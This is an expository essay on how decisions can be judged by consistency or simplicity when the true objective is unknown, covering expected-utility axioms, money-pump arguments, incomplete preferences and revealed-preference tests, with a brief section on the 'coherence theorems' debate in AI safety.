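# Consistency and simplicity as stand-ins for correct decisions when the true objective is unknown

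## What it means to judge a decision without knowing the goal

People usually judge a decision by whether it serves its goal. A chess move, for example, is good if it helps to win the game. Many decisions cannot be judged this way, because nobody can state the goal in full or find out whether the decision served it. People then judge the decision by something they can check. Economists and decision theorists mostly look at consistency, which is whether a person's choices agree with one another under some stated rule. Philosophers and statisticians often look at simplicity, and favour the decision that follows from a few principles or a short formula. Consistency and simplicity then stand in for the true objective, which is what the decision ought to serve, whether or not anyone can state it.

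An insurance office has this problem when it has more claims than investigators and must pick which claims deserve a closer look. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gave a task of this kind to two language models, which chose from a pool of 30 claims, two to four at a time. There was no list of correct picks. Claims experts could have supplied one at some expense, but experts differ, so the list would have depended on which experts were chosen.

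Seeing how the picks turn out does not solve the problem either, because, as Helzner points out, a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. An adjuster who forwards a claim with every sign of fraud has decided well even if the claimant proves honest, and an adjuster who tosses a coin will sometimes catch a cheat. Even over many similar cases, where luck averages out, choices that were sensible given what the adjuster knew can score badly against a record compiled by someone who knew more. Outcomes measure the quality of decisions only if the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough experience to learn the real probabilities, and Helzner was not willing to assume either for the insurance task.

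### Three kinds of unknown objective

Sometimes a goal exists but nobody can write it down. An experienced teacher can often tell which of two essays is better without being able to state the standard in a way that a stranger could apply. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, name film reviews, school grades and magistrates' sentences as work with no agreed benchmark. People can write an approximation, such as a marking scheme, and can often recognise a case in which it goes wrong, but they cannot list all such cases beforehand.

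In other situations the goal is easy to state but the results are hard to observe. An insurer, for example, wants to catch fraudulent claims without spending more on investigations than it saves. But it pays the claims it doesn't investigate, and it seldom learns which of them were honest.

There may also be no settled goal to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Someone can think carefully about this choice and still be unable to rank the options. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes the economist Amartya Sen's view that such gaps can remain after any amount of reasoning, because the underlying conflict of values may have no resolution. Sen advises looking for a "maximal" option, which no available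 alternative beats, rather than insisting on an "optimal" one, which is at least as good as every alternative. If the literacy and longevity options cannot be ranked, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

A decision-maker can be wrong about a goal that nobody has written down, or about results that nobody will ever see. If the goal is unsettled, there may be nothing to be wrong about, and an examiner who demands a definite ranking is asking the decision-maker to make one up. Real cases mix these three situations. When a magistrate passes sentence, the aims are hard to state fully, the effects are hard to trace, and the aims (punishment, deterrence, reform) may have no agreed order of importance.

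### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond named two ways of assessing a judgment. Correspondence is agreement between the judgment and the facts, while coherence, or consistency, is agreement among the person's judgments. A weather forecaster does well on correspondence if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Coherence requires much less, only that the chance of rain and the chance of no rain add up to 100%. Coherence is the only one of the two that anyone can apply when there is no test of accuracy, and Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's 1996 remark that such a test may be unavailable "in principle or fact".

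A person's beliefs can be coherent and still badly wrong. In *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009), Dunwoody repeats the psychologist Jonathan Baron's example of someone who gives a coin a .90 probability of landing heads and a .10 probability of landing tails. These probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but they don't match the coin's actual odds. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give another example in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* It is coherent to believe that there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. Researchers estimate that about 330,000 people died in South Africa because Thabo Mbeki's government, which held a similar belief, did not introduce a timely treatment programme. Someone who believes there is a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because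 the figures add up to 100.9%, but is much nearer the truth.

These examples concern beliefs. Preferences are harder to fit into the scheme because no fact about the world makes it accurate to prefer tea to coffee. Polonioli (2015) reports in *The uses and abuses of the coherence* that some psychologists have therefore held that preferences have no correspondence test. Polonioli doubts that this follows, since one can still ask whether a preference helps its owner achieve something. He would replace Hammond's distinction between coherence and correspondence with one between following a rule of rationality and reaching a goal. Dunwoody keeps Hammond's two criteria and adds the attainment of goals as a third. The disagreement is largely about labels. For decisions, correspondence must be defined broadly enough to include achieving a goal as well as matching a fact. When the objective is unknown,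 both the goal and whether a decision achieves it are in doubt.

Helzner applies the same contrast to choices. An examiner can score them against a key that records the option an informed judge would select for each problem, or against a stated standard of consistency that specifies how choices should respond to probabilities and stakes. Scoring against the standard makes no claim about what goes on in the chooser's head. The two scores can differ in either direction. Someone whose values differ from those of the key's author may be entirely consistent and still disagree with the key, while someone else may match the key on one problem and break the standard on the next. To score without a key, the examiner must name the standard and accept that the verdict depends on it. Helzner uses expected utility to measure degrees of conformity, but does not argue that it is the only correct theory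 of rational choice.

### Utility and the four axioms

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worthy of choice. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Choices that involve chance require more information than the order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example of three holiday destinations to show how to get it.

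Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the chances until she is indifferent. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. That is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

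EU = (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale.

All this takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four requirements on preferences, known as axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or holds the two exactly equal in value.
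2. Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the person faces, in place of each, a lottery giving the same chance of that option and otherwise the same third option C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy their four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The proof requires her to have preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries. She doesn't have to calculate anything for an observer to be able to describe her as maximising expected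 utility, as long as her preferences satisfy the axioms.

Every axiom is open to dispute. Many philosophers deny that reason requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgments people have, and people need not have one about everything. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that a person with intransitive preferences would accept one by one but that would leave her worse off by her own standards. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who would refuse to risk death for ten dollars, however small the risk, though the same people accept a small risk of death when they cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note.

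Independence has the most famous counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice removes the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now switch to the larger prize. This switch violates independence, because the part removed was common to both options. Yet the people who switch have a reason that does not sound foolish, which is that in the first choice they could have had the money for sure.

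Helzner notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi read the same choices differently. If people cannot fully compare the options, their choices violate completeness but not independence. So an examiner cannot tell from an inconsistency alone which requirement the person has given up, let alone whether giving it up was a mistake.

### Reversing every preference

Suppose a second traveller reverses every preference of the first. Her utilities are 1 minus the first traveller's, which gives 1 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. The lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 1/4 for her, so she too finds it as good as Bangkok. Her expected utility for any lottery is likewise 1 minus the first traveller's, so she ranks all lotteries in the reverse order.

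Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. Reversing a ranking leaves every pair of options comparable and creates no cycles, so completeness and transitivity still hold. Continuity holds because the lotteries that matched a middle option before still match it. Independence holds because if adding a common ingredient to two options never changed their order, it never changes the reverse order either. An examiner who checks only consistency must therefore give both travellers the same mark, even though if one has the right objective, the other is as wrong as possible.

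These are not the only two candidates. Three cities have six possible orders without ties, and in each order the middle city can sit anywhere between the other two. All of these arrangements are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that there are "many ways to have consistent preference attitudes", so consistency alone cannot pick out the right one.

If we know from outside information that Cardiff is better than Amsterdam, we can rule out three of the six orders, including the reversed one. If we can also trust the first traveller's answer about the lottery, only one utility function remains. Consistency can help us use judgments we have reason to trust to assess those we don't, but the trusted judgments have to come from another source.

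Sen's objection goes further. Economists often test choices by the rule that a person who picks x when y is available must not, on another occasion, pick y when x is available. In Sen's example, which Osmani retells, a dinner guest leaves the last apple on the table but would have taken one if there had been several. The guest breaks the rule, even though both choices are right by the guest's own goals, which include not looking greedy. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as objectives, values or norms.

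The guest's choices are consistent if taking the last apple and taking one of several count as different options. That is a fair description of the case, but only someone who already knows that the guest cares about manners would think to separate the two. If an examiner may redraw the options freely, no choice will ever count as inconsistent, so the examiner needs some idea of the objective to run the test that was supposed to replace it. A rough idea is often enough, and in the insurance office it may not be hard to agree which claims count as alike, but the test still depends on having some idea of the objective.

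### Necessary, correlated or sufficient

Someone who recommends a stand-in may be claiming that it is necessary for correctness, sufficient for it, or correlated with it. If the stand-in is necessary, every correct decision has it, so a decision that lacks it is wrong. If it is sufficient, every decision that has it is correct. If it is correlated, decisions that have it are correct more often than decisions that lack it. People who argue for consistency often establish one of these claims and then rely on another.

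The two travellers show that consistency is not sufficient for correctness. Whether it is necessary depends on the objective. If the true objective takes the form of a utility function, anyone who always serves it has consistent preferences, so an inconsistency proves that there is an error somewhere, though not where. This proof fails if the objective is unsettled, because completeness then requires rankings that the objective does not contain. It also fails if the examiner has described the options badly. Even when the proof holds, it applies only to a set of choices as a whole, and a single choice can be correct however muddled the others are.

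Testing whether consistency or simplicity correlates with correct decisions requires an experiment on a task with known answers. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (Weiss and Shanteau, 2003) proposes an index for judging experts when the correct answers are unknown. The index divides discrimination, which is how much a judge's answers vary between different cases, by inconsistency, which is how much they vary when the same case is repeated. It includes discrimination because an adjuster who rates every claim five out of ten is perfectly consistent, but the ratings are useless because they don't distinguish one claim from another.

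Weiss and colleagues then tried the index on tasks with known answers. Twenty college students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. The researchers ranked the members of each group by the index and again by how far their answers or putts were from the correct answer or target. The two rankings correlated at .46 for arithmetic and .68 for golf, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A different measure of consistency, how well the students' answers fitted the pattern of addition or multiplication, correlated with neither accuracy nor the index, so the kind of consistency measured seems to matter.

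These correlations are respectable, but they come from very small groups of people who knew what they were aiming for. The golfers knew where the target was, and the students knew what addition is. Magistrates have no such clear target, so results from putting are weak evidence about sentencing. Weiss and colleagues describe the index as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. For example, an adjuster who mistakenly gave the highest scores to the most honest claims would have the same index as one who scored them the right way round, because subtracting every score from ten leaves the index unchanged.

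### What simplicity means

Simplicity needs the same test, but the term must be defined first. In every sense that matters here, it means shortness of description, though different fields measure this differently. Moral philosophers usually count principles, so a theory with one principle is simpler than a theory with seven. Statisticians count adjustable parameters, the numbers a modeller can tune to fit a formula to the data. They worry that a formula with too many parameters will overfit, meaning it will follow the errors in the data as well as the pattern. Computer scientists measure the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour.

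Measures of simplicity do not always agree. "Maximise total happiness" is one principle, but a program that could recognise happiness would be very long. The formula sin(ax) has only one adjustable parameter, a, but tuning it can reproduce any pattern of positive and negative values at suitably placed points, so the formula is far more flexible than its parameter count suggests.

When psychologists praise simple rules of thumb, they mean "simple" in another sense. The "fast-and-frugal heuristics" that Polonioli discusses let people decide using less time and information. A short rule does not necessarily do this. "Investigate every claim in full" is five words long, but following it would cost more than the office could afford.

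What people value may not have a short description, so there is no general reason to think a correct rule must be simple. Simplicity is clearly not sufficient either. The rule "Pay every claim" has one principle, no adjustable parameters and a one-line program, and an office that follows it will never contradict itself. People who favour simplicity therefore look for the simplest rule that fits some set of judgments or choices, and the value of that rule depends partly on how trustworthy those judgments are.

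## The money-pump argument for consistent preferences

The money-pump argument is meant to show that every sensible decision-maker needs consistent preferences, even though someone who has them may be pursuing the wrong objective. The argument suits cases in which nobody can state the true objective, because it relies only on the preferences a person already has.

### Three contracts and a corrupt dean

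Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original example from 1955. A university has offered an academic a full professorship with a salary of $5,000 (contract A). She could instead become an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). When two salaries differ by $500, she prefers the grander title, so she ranks A above B and B above C. When they differ by $1,000, she prefers the money, so she ranks C above A.

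The dean will exchange contracts for a bribe of $20 each time. She pays the dean to exchange A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, because she prefers each new contract to the one she holds. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dean can repeat the same exchanges.

Sensible people can end up with a cycle like this. People who are unsure of their objective often compare options on several criteria and favour whichever option does better on most of them. Suppose three plans rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on cost, B, C, A on speed and C, A, B on safety. Plan A beats B on cost and safety, B beats C on cost and speed, and C beats A on speed and safety. A three-member committee would produce the same cycle if each member held one of these rankings and they voted on the plans two at a time.

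The dean's scheme fails, however, if the academic knows all the offers in advance. She can see that if she exchanged C for B, she would then pay to go back to A, and would end up with A and less money. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C. She has paid one bribe, but she hasn't wasted it, because she prefers C to her original contract.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which he devised with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The dean first asks for $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer her a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. She reasons backwards. She would accept C if he offered it, because she prefers C to A. Refusing B would thus leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay the $20 would then leave her with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $20, so she pays,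 although she could have kept both A and the money by refusing all three offers. She loses money despite her foresight, and with a longer sequence of the same kind Gustafsson gets her to pay more than a million dollars.

To conclude that her preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs six premises:

1. Anyone who prefers A to B prefers it by some margin, so there is a slightly worse version of A, such as A with $20 less, that she still prefers to B.
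2. She reasons backwards from the last choice, and trusts herself to choose rationally at every point that she could reach without an irrational choice.
3. At each choice, only the options still open to her matter. What she could have had earlier is irrelevant.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. The sequence of offers is possible.
6. If certain preferences would force a person into irrationality in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

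Because of the last premise, the argument doesn't depend on how many corrupt deans there are. Gustafsson thinks that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Whether people with cyclic preferences really lose money is a separate question that needs experiments. Someone who cares only about making better decisions may therefore reasonably find the argument less pressing, since she has little reason to correct a fault that never loses her money.

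Many critics reject the third premise. They say the academic could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to her plan. Gustafsson replies that when the dean finally offers her C, she prefers it to A, and merely having made a plan gives her no reason to turn it down. If she changes her preferences to stop wanting C, she has conceded that the old ones were at fault. Critics can also remove the cycle by redescribing the outcomes, as with Sen's dinner guest.

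Philosophers have built money pumps for other departures from expected utility. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red than from an urn whose mixture they don't know. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that people who avoid unknown odds, or who seek them out, will also give up something they could have kept and get nothing in return. Unlike the usual arguments from backward reasoning, theirs does not assume that rational people expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

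### Paying different prices to save a life

Few people will ever meet the dean, but every health service has a budget. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He counts every life equally and doesn't care about money for its own sake. These are some of his options:

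| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Liver transplant for Johnny, aged five | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |

Suppose Robert spends a million dollars on the transplant, which saves one person, while ten wards each lack a dialysis machine that would save three. The same money would buy all ten machines and save 30 people. He could therefore save 29 more people at no extra cost by buying the machines instead, and we can conclude this without knowing what a life is worth.

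More generally, suppose the last life saved in one programme costs p dollars and the next life saved in another would cost only q dollars. Moving a small sum M from the expensive programme to the cheap one changes the number of lives saved by

M/q − M/p

This is positive whenever q is less than p. Putting a value on each life multiplies the gain by that value, which changes its size but can never turn it into a loss. The comparison has to use the cost of saving the last life and the next one, since a programme with a low average cost may already have treated everyone it can treat cheaply.

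As Robert moves money, he uses up the best places for dialysis machines and cuts the least effective transplants, so the two prices approach each other. Once no transfer would help, he will be funding everything below a certain price per life, say $500,000, and nothing above it. An observer could then describe him as valuing a life at $500,000, even if he has never thought of such a figure. If he had no options costing between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, $510,000 and $590,000 would describe him equally well.

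Large projects complicate this a little. With $4 million left, Robert might have to spend it on saving 8 people because he can't afford a $5 million project that would save 15. In the psychology experiment from which Yudkowsky took the story, most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Their anger is understandable, but a hospital that refuses to compare a transplant with other spending still pays some price for each life it saves, without knowing what those prices are or whether they are consistent.

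For someone who doesn't know the true objective, this is a stronger argument than the dean's. It doesn't require an exploiter or a theory of whether people should keep to their plans, and the loss is the patients who die under the hospital's ordinary budget. But Robert still has to know something about the objective, namely that the money is for saving lives and that one life counts as much as another.

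Yudkowsky also considers what happens if Robert doesn't count lives equally. Suppose he thinks saving one ten-year-old is as good as saving five seventy-year-olds. If he moves $100,000 from a programme that would save 8 old people to one that would save 2 children, 6 fewer people survive. By his standards he has still gained, because 2 children count as much as 10 old people. Paying for Johnny's transplant would not be wasteful either if Johnny counted for more than 30 dialysis patients. A difference in price is therefore evidence of waste only if we can put a limit on how much more one patient could count than another. Few people would defend a ratio of 30 to 1, but a ratio of 2 to 1 might reflect a preference for the young.

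Robert can still waste lives if he trades them at rates that conflict. Suppose he gives up 8 old people to save 2 children in one department. Elsewhere he gives up one child to save 2 old people, and another child to save 3. Together, the three trades save no additional children, and 3 more old people die. (Yudkowsky uses the same numbers for someone trading apples and oranges.) This is a loss however Robert weighs old lives against young ones, as long as old people's lives count for something. The test assumes that he regards all the children as alike, and all the old people too. If he treats each patient as a separate case, no two of his trades involve the same goods, and nobody can show that their rates conflict.

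Yudkowsky claims that if no consistent set of rates fits Robert's choices, he could have saved more people in some group without saving fewer in any other. That is true if Robert can divide his projects finely, but not always if he can't. Suppose he has only three possible budgets, which would save 10 children, 10 old people, or 4 of each. If he saves 4 of each, he can't switch to another budget without saving fewer people in one of the groups. But no fixed exchange rate between the groups would lead him to choose this budget. If he counts the groups equally, saving 10 people is better than saving 8, and if he counts one group for more, saving 10 of that group is better still. He might choose 4 of each because it seems fair. Tossing a coin between the other two budgets would save 5 of each on average, but that is better than 4 of each only if he judges a gamble by its average result.

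### Options that cannot be ranked

The academic and the wasteful administrator both make comparisons that conflict. A person can also fail to meet expected utility theory's standard of consistency by declining to compare two options, which the axiom of completeness forbids. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and independence rely on completeness, though his argument against cycles does not. His argument for continuity, which he describes as not quite a money-pump argument, relies on all three of the other axioms.

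AI safety researchers want to know whether advanced AI systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility, and many have written that "coherence theorems" settle the question. They say mathematicians have proved that anyone whose choices can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse than some available alternative in one respect she cares about and better in none.

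In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that breaking one of their four axioms leads to waste. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that also derives a person's probabilities from her preferences, but it doesn't show this either. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Showing that incomplete preferences lead to waste requires a money-pump argument, whose premises may be false.

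Suppose an official is running programme A, which teaches 100 people to read. Programme A-minus is the same but teaches 99. Programme B would instead enable 50 people to reach the age of sixty. She prefers A to A-minus, but after careful thought she cannot rank B against either of them. She doesn't consider A and B exactly equal, because then she would prefer B to A-minus, which teaches one fewer person than A.

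Now someone offers her B in exchange for A. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. They then offer her A-minus in exchange for B, and she may accept this too, for the same reason. If she does, she has gone from 100 readers to 99 and gained nothing. But unlike the academic with the three contracts, she could have refused either exchange without going against any of her preferences.

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you consider worse than one you have already turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. Once the official has given up A for B, she doesn't take A-minus. She can keep B without going against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to B.

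Thornley shows that even in a longer series of offers, the policy will never force her to choose something she likes less, if she knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. Because she foresaw that choice, she would have turned down X only if at least one of the two was no worse than X. The policy could force her to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y, for being worse than X, and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and she would never have turned down X.

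Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, a person considers all the plans still acceptable to her and chooses any that was not worse than another of them earlier on. Someone who follows this rule and reasons backwards avoids sure losses and doesn't miss sure gains, even when chance affects which choices she will face. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that rational agents need not be representable as maximising expected utility.

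### Replies to Thornley

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in an online discussion that whenever someone has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and she would have no grounds to object. But under Thornley's policy, she can refuse the one swap that would complete the loss. Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's example to a rock, which nobody can exploit, but only because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of something powerful and effective that has incomplete preferences and still wastes nothing.

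Yudkowsky is right that avoiding waste is easy for anyone who wants very little. A person who couldn't rank any options would never waste anything, but would also be useless as an administrator. The official, by contrast, wants more readers and longer lives and acts on both wishes, though she has no rate of exchange between them.

Another participant pointed out that the policy makes the official look as though her preferences were complete. Once she has exchanged A for B, she will always refuse A-minus, just as she would if she preferred B. Thornley accepted that something like this can happen. But he said it happens only after someone has turned down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen. Petersen proves limits on how far it can go, and gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking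 towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it preferred hay before it set off.

The objection with most force, in my example of two kinds of benefit, concerns gains that the official might miss.

Suppose she thinks that any rate from a quarter of a longer life to one longer life per reader is reasonable, and cannot narrow it down. One district offers her 6 longer lives in exchange for 10 readers, and another offers 12 readers in exchange for 4 longer lives. Some of her reasonable rates favour each exchange and some oppose it, so she may refuse both. Accepting both, however, would have gained her 2 readers and 2 longer lives. Anyone with a single fixed rate would have accepted at least one, because the first exchange is a gain if a reader is worth less than 0.6 of a longer life, and the second is a gain if a reader is worth more than a third of one.

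The official can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires, if she knows that both offers may come. Someone with a fixed rate doesn't need to know this, because she can judge the offers one at a time. This is a practical advantage of complete preferences, and it may explain why John Wentworth, who had once defended incomplete preferences, changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Petersen's results show that this isn't so for someone who plans ahead by the right rule, but an official who settles each request as it arrives is still at risk.

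Incomplete preferences also raise a problem unrelated to exploitation. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) proves that, for incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options, the independence axiom conflicts with a principle called Negative Dominance. Under this seemingly obvious principle, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the other. In the example of the two districts, suppose the official tosses a coin to decide which of the two exchanges to accept. On average she gains one reader and one longer life, so the toss is better than doing nothing at every rate she considers reasonable. Yet she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to doing nothing.

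### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump with A, A-minus and B doesn't force anyone to lose. He constructs another pump that does, using the idea that a sensible person takes precautions against her own later choices. She should take what she can have now if going on to a further choice might leave her with something worse and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers.

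Suppose the official is again running the programme that teaches 100 people to read. She will receive up to four offers to exchange it, in this order, and accepting any of them ends the process:

1. A programme that teaches 99 people to read.
2. A programme that teaches 98 people to read.
3. A programme that enables 50 people to reach sixty.
4. A programme that enables 49 people to reach sixty.

She cannot rank any of the reading programmes against either of the programmes that lengthen lives. If she reached the last offer, she might therefore accept 49 longer lives or keep her 100 readers. So if she refused 50 longer lives, she might end up with 49, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to 50. As a precaution, she would accept the 50. When she is offered 98 readers, she is therefore choosing between 98 readers and 50 longer lives, and might choose either. So if she refused 99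 readers, she might end up with 98, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to 99. She therefore accepts 99 readers, although she could have kept 100 by refusing every offer.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump as well. An official who follows it knows that after turning down 50 longer lives she would not accept 49, and that after turning down 99 readers she would not accept 98, so she can safely refuse the opening offer. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy of following a plan as long as you don't prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he denies that rationality requires it. By the time the official can choose 49 longer lives, the 50 are no longer available, and she has no preference between the 49 and her 100 readers. He sees no reason why an option she can no longer have should make one of these choices irrational.

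The usual reason for ignoring lost options is that dwelling on them makes people worse off, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The official loses nothing by remembering hers, because she has no preference about the last choice on its own, and keeping the 100 readers ensures that her choices as a whole are not wasteful. Gustafsson may still be right that accepting the 49 would not be irrational at that moment. But that would show only that people with incomplete preferences can go wrong if they don't adopt a policy, which they are free to do.

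Economists had already found that avoiding exploitation requires less consistency than people often suppose. In *On money pumps* (2001), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement of "maximal opportunism", roughly that a person takes the gains open to her. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They had to add two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking from maximal opportunism. Anyone who argues from avoiding waste to expected utility has to defend such conditions separately.

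### Whether an inconsistent person has reason to change

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has raised a doubt about even the simplest money pump. The critic tells the academic that she has lost $60 for nothing. But by her own preferences, she made three improvements, each worth more than the $20 it cost. Grace asks why the academic should change her preferences because of the loss, rather than conclude from the improvements that the loss doesn't matter.

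Grace's own example is someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person is implicitly indifferent between $1 and $2, and by repeatedly trading at both rates could end up with almost any combination of apples and money without minding any of the trades. If they can value anything at any amount, they can justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent. Grace notes that a few inconsistencies don't seem to make real people regard everything as equally good, and that people tend to become more consistent over time. She asks what explains this, since their preferences alone don't seem to.

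One answer is that people trust some of their preferences more than others. The academic is probably less sure that a title is worth $500 of salary than that she would prefer the same job with an extra $60. If so, she has a reason to revise her view of titles and keep her view of money. But this reason depends on how confident she is in each judgment, and a list of her preferences doesn't include her confidence.

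Robert is in an easier position because he has an aim behind his individual choices. He wants to save lives, so he has a reason to care when he learns that he could have saved 29 more for the same money. The academic's choices might also be meant to serve an aim, such as a satisfying career, that she can't state precisely. Going round in a circle does nothing for that aim and costs her $60. If she has no such aim, only preferences between pairs of jobs, Grace's question is much harder to answer.

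Avoidable waste is therefore a fault under many objectives, including some that nobody can state in full, but a decision-maker can avoid it while pursuing any of a great many objectives. One hospital could count all patients equally, another could count each child as five old people, and a third could count each old person as five children. All three could spend their budgets without waste, but different people would die in each. An auditor might be able to infer from the accounts how much weight each hospital gives to the young and the old, but not which weighting is right.

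## Scoring choices by how consistent they are

A money pump works only on someone who receives the right offers. Economists can also test the consistency of choices people have already made, such as a household's grocery purchases. They can give each person a consistency score without knowing what that person wants.

### Revealed preference

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists infer that she likes the bundle she bought at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, they infer that she likes her own strictly better, because otherwise she would have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on more goods. They call this a revealed preference. They assume that she always prefers having more and that she bought what she meant to buy.

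Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for $5. Two apples and one pear would have cost $4, so she prefers the bundle with more pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for $5. Monday's bundle would now have cost $4, so she prefers the bundle with more apples. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other, so her choices conflict.

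A conflict can also run through a longer chain, in which she picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out conflicts of any length. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. A shopper who buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ directly reveals that she likes it at least as much as x₂ if

p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂

She reveals the same thing indirectly if a chain of such comparisons leads from x₁ to x₂. GARP requires that whenever she has revealed, directly or indirectly, that she likes x₁ at least as much as x₂, then at the prices p₂ at which she bought x₂,

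p₂·x₁ ≥ p₂·x₂

In words, she never pays for a bundle when one that she has ranked at least as high is cheaper.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces how economists developed this test. Samuelson proposed the weak axiom, a version for pairs of choices, in 1938, and Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. In 1967 Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function gives every bundle the shopper bought at least as high a number as anything else she could have afforded at the time.

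The choices of someone who maximises a utility function cannot form a cycle, because utility would have to rise around the cycle and still end where it began. Afriat proved the harder converse, that whenever the list contains no conflict, there is a utility function that fits it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every possible lottery, but Afriat's requires only a list of purchases. The examiner doesn't have to guess the function's shape, and usually many functions fit.

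### The efficiency index

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and most people violate it at least once in a long list of choices. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far a list falls short of passing. The examiner picks a fraction e and treats the shopper as having turned down a bundle only if it cost no more than e times what she spent. When e is 1, this is the original test. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and conflicts disappear. The index is the highest e at which no conflict remains.

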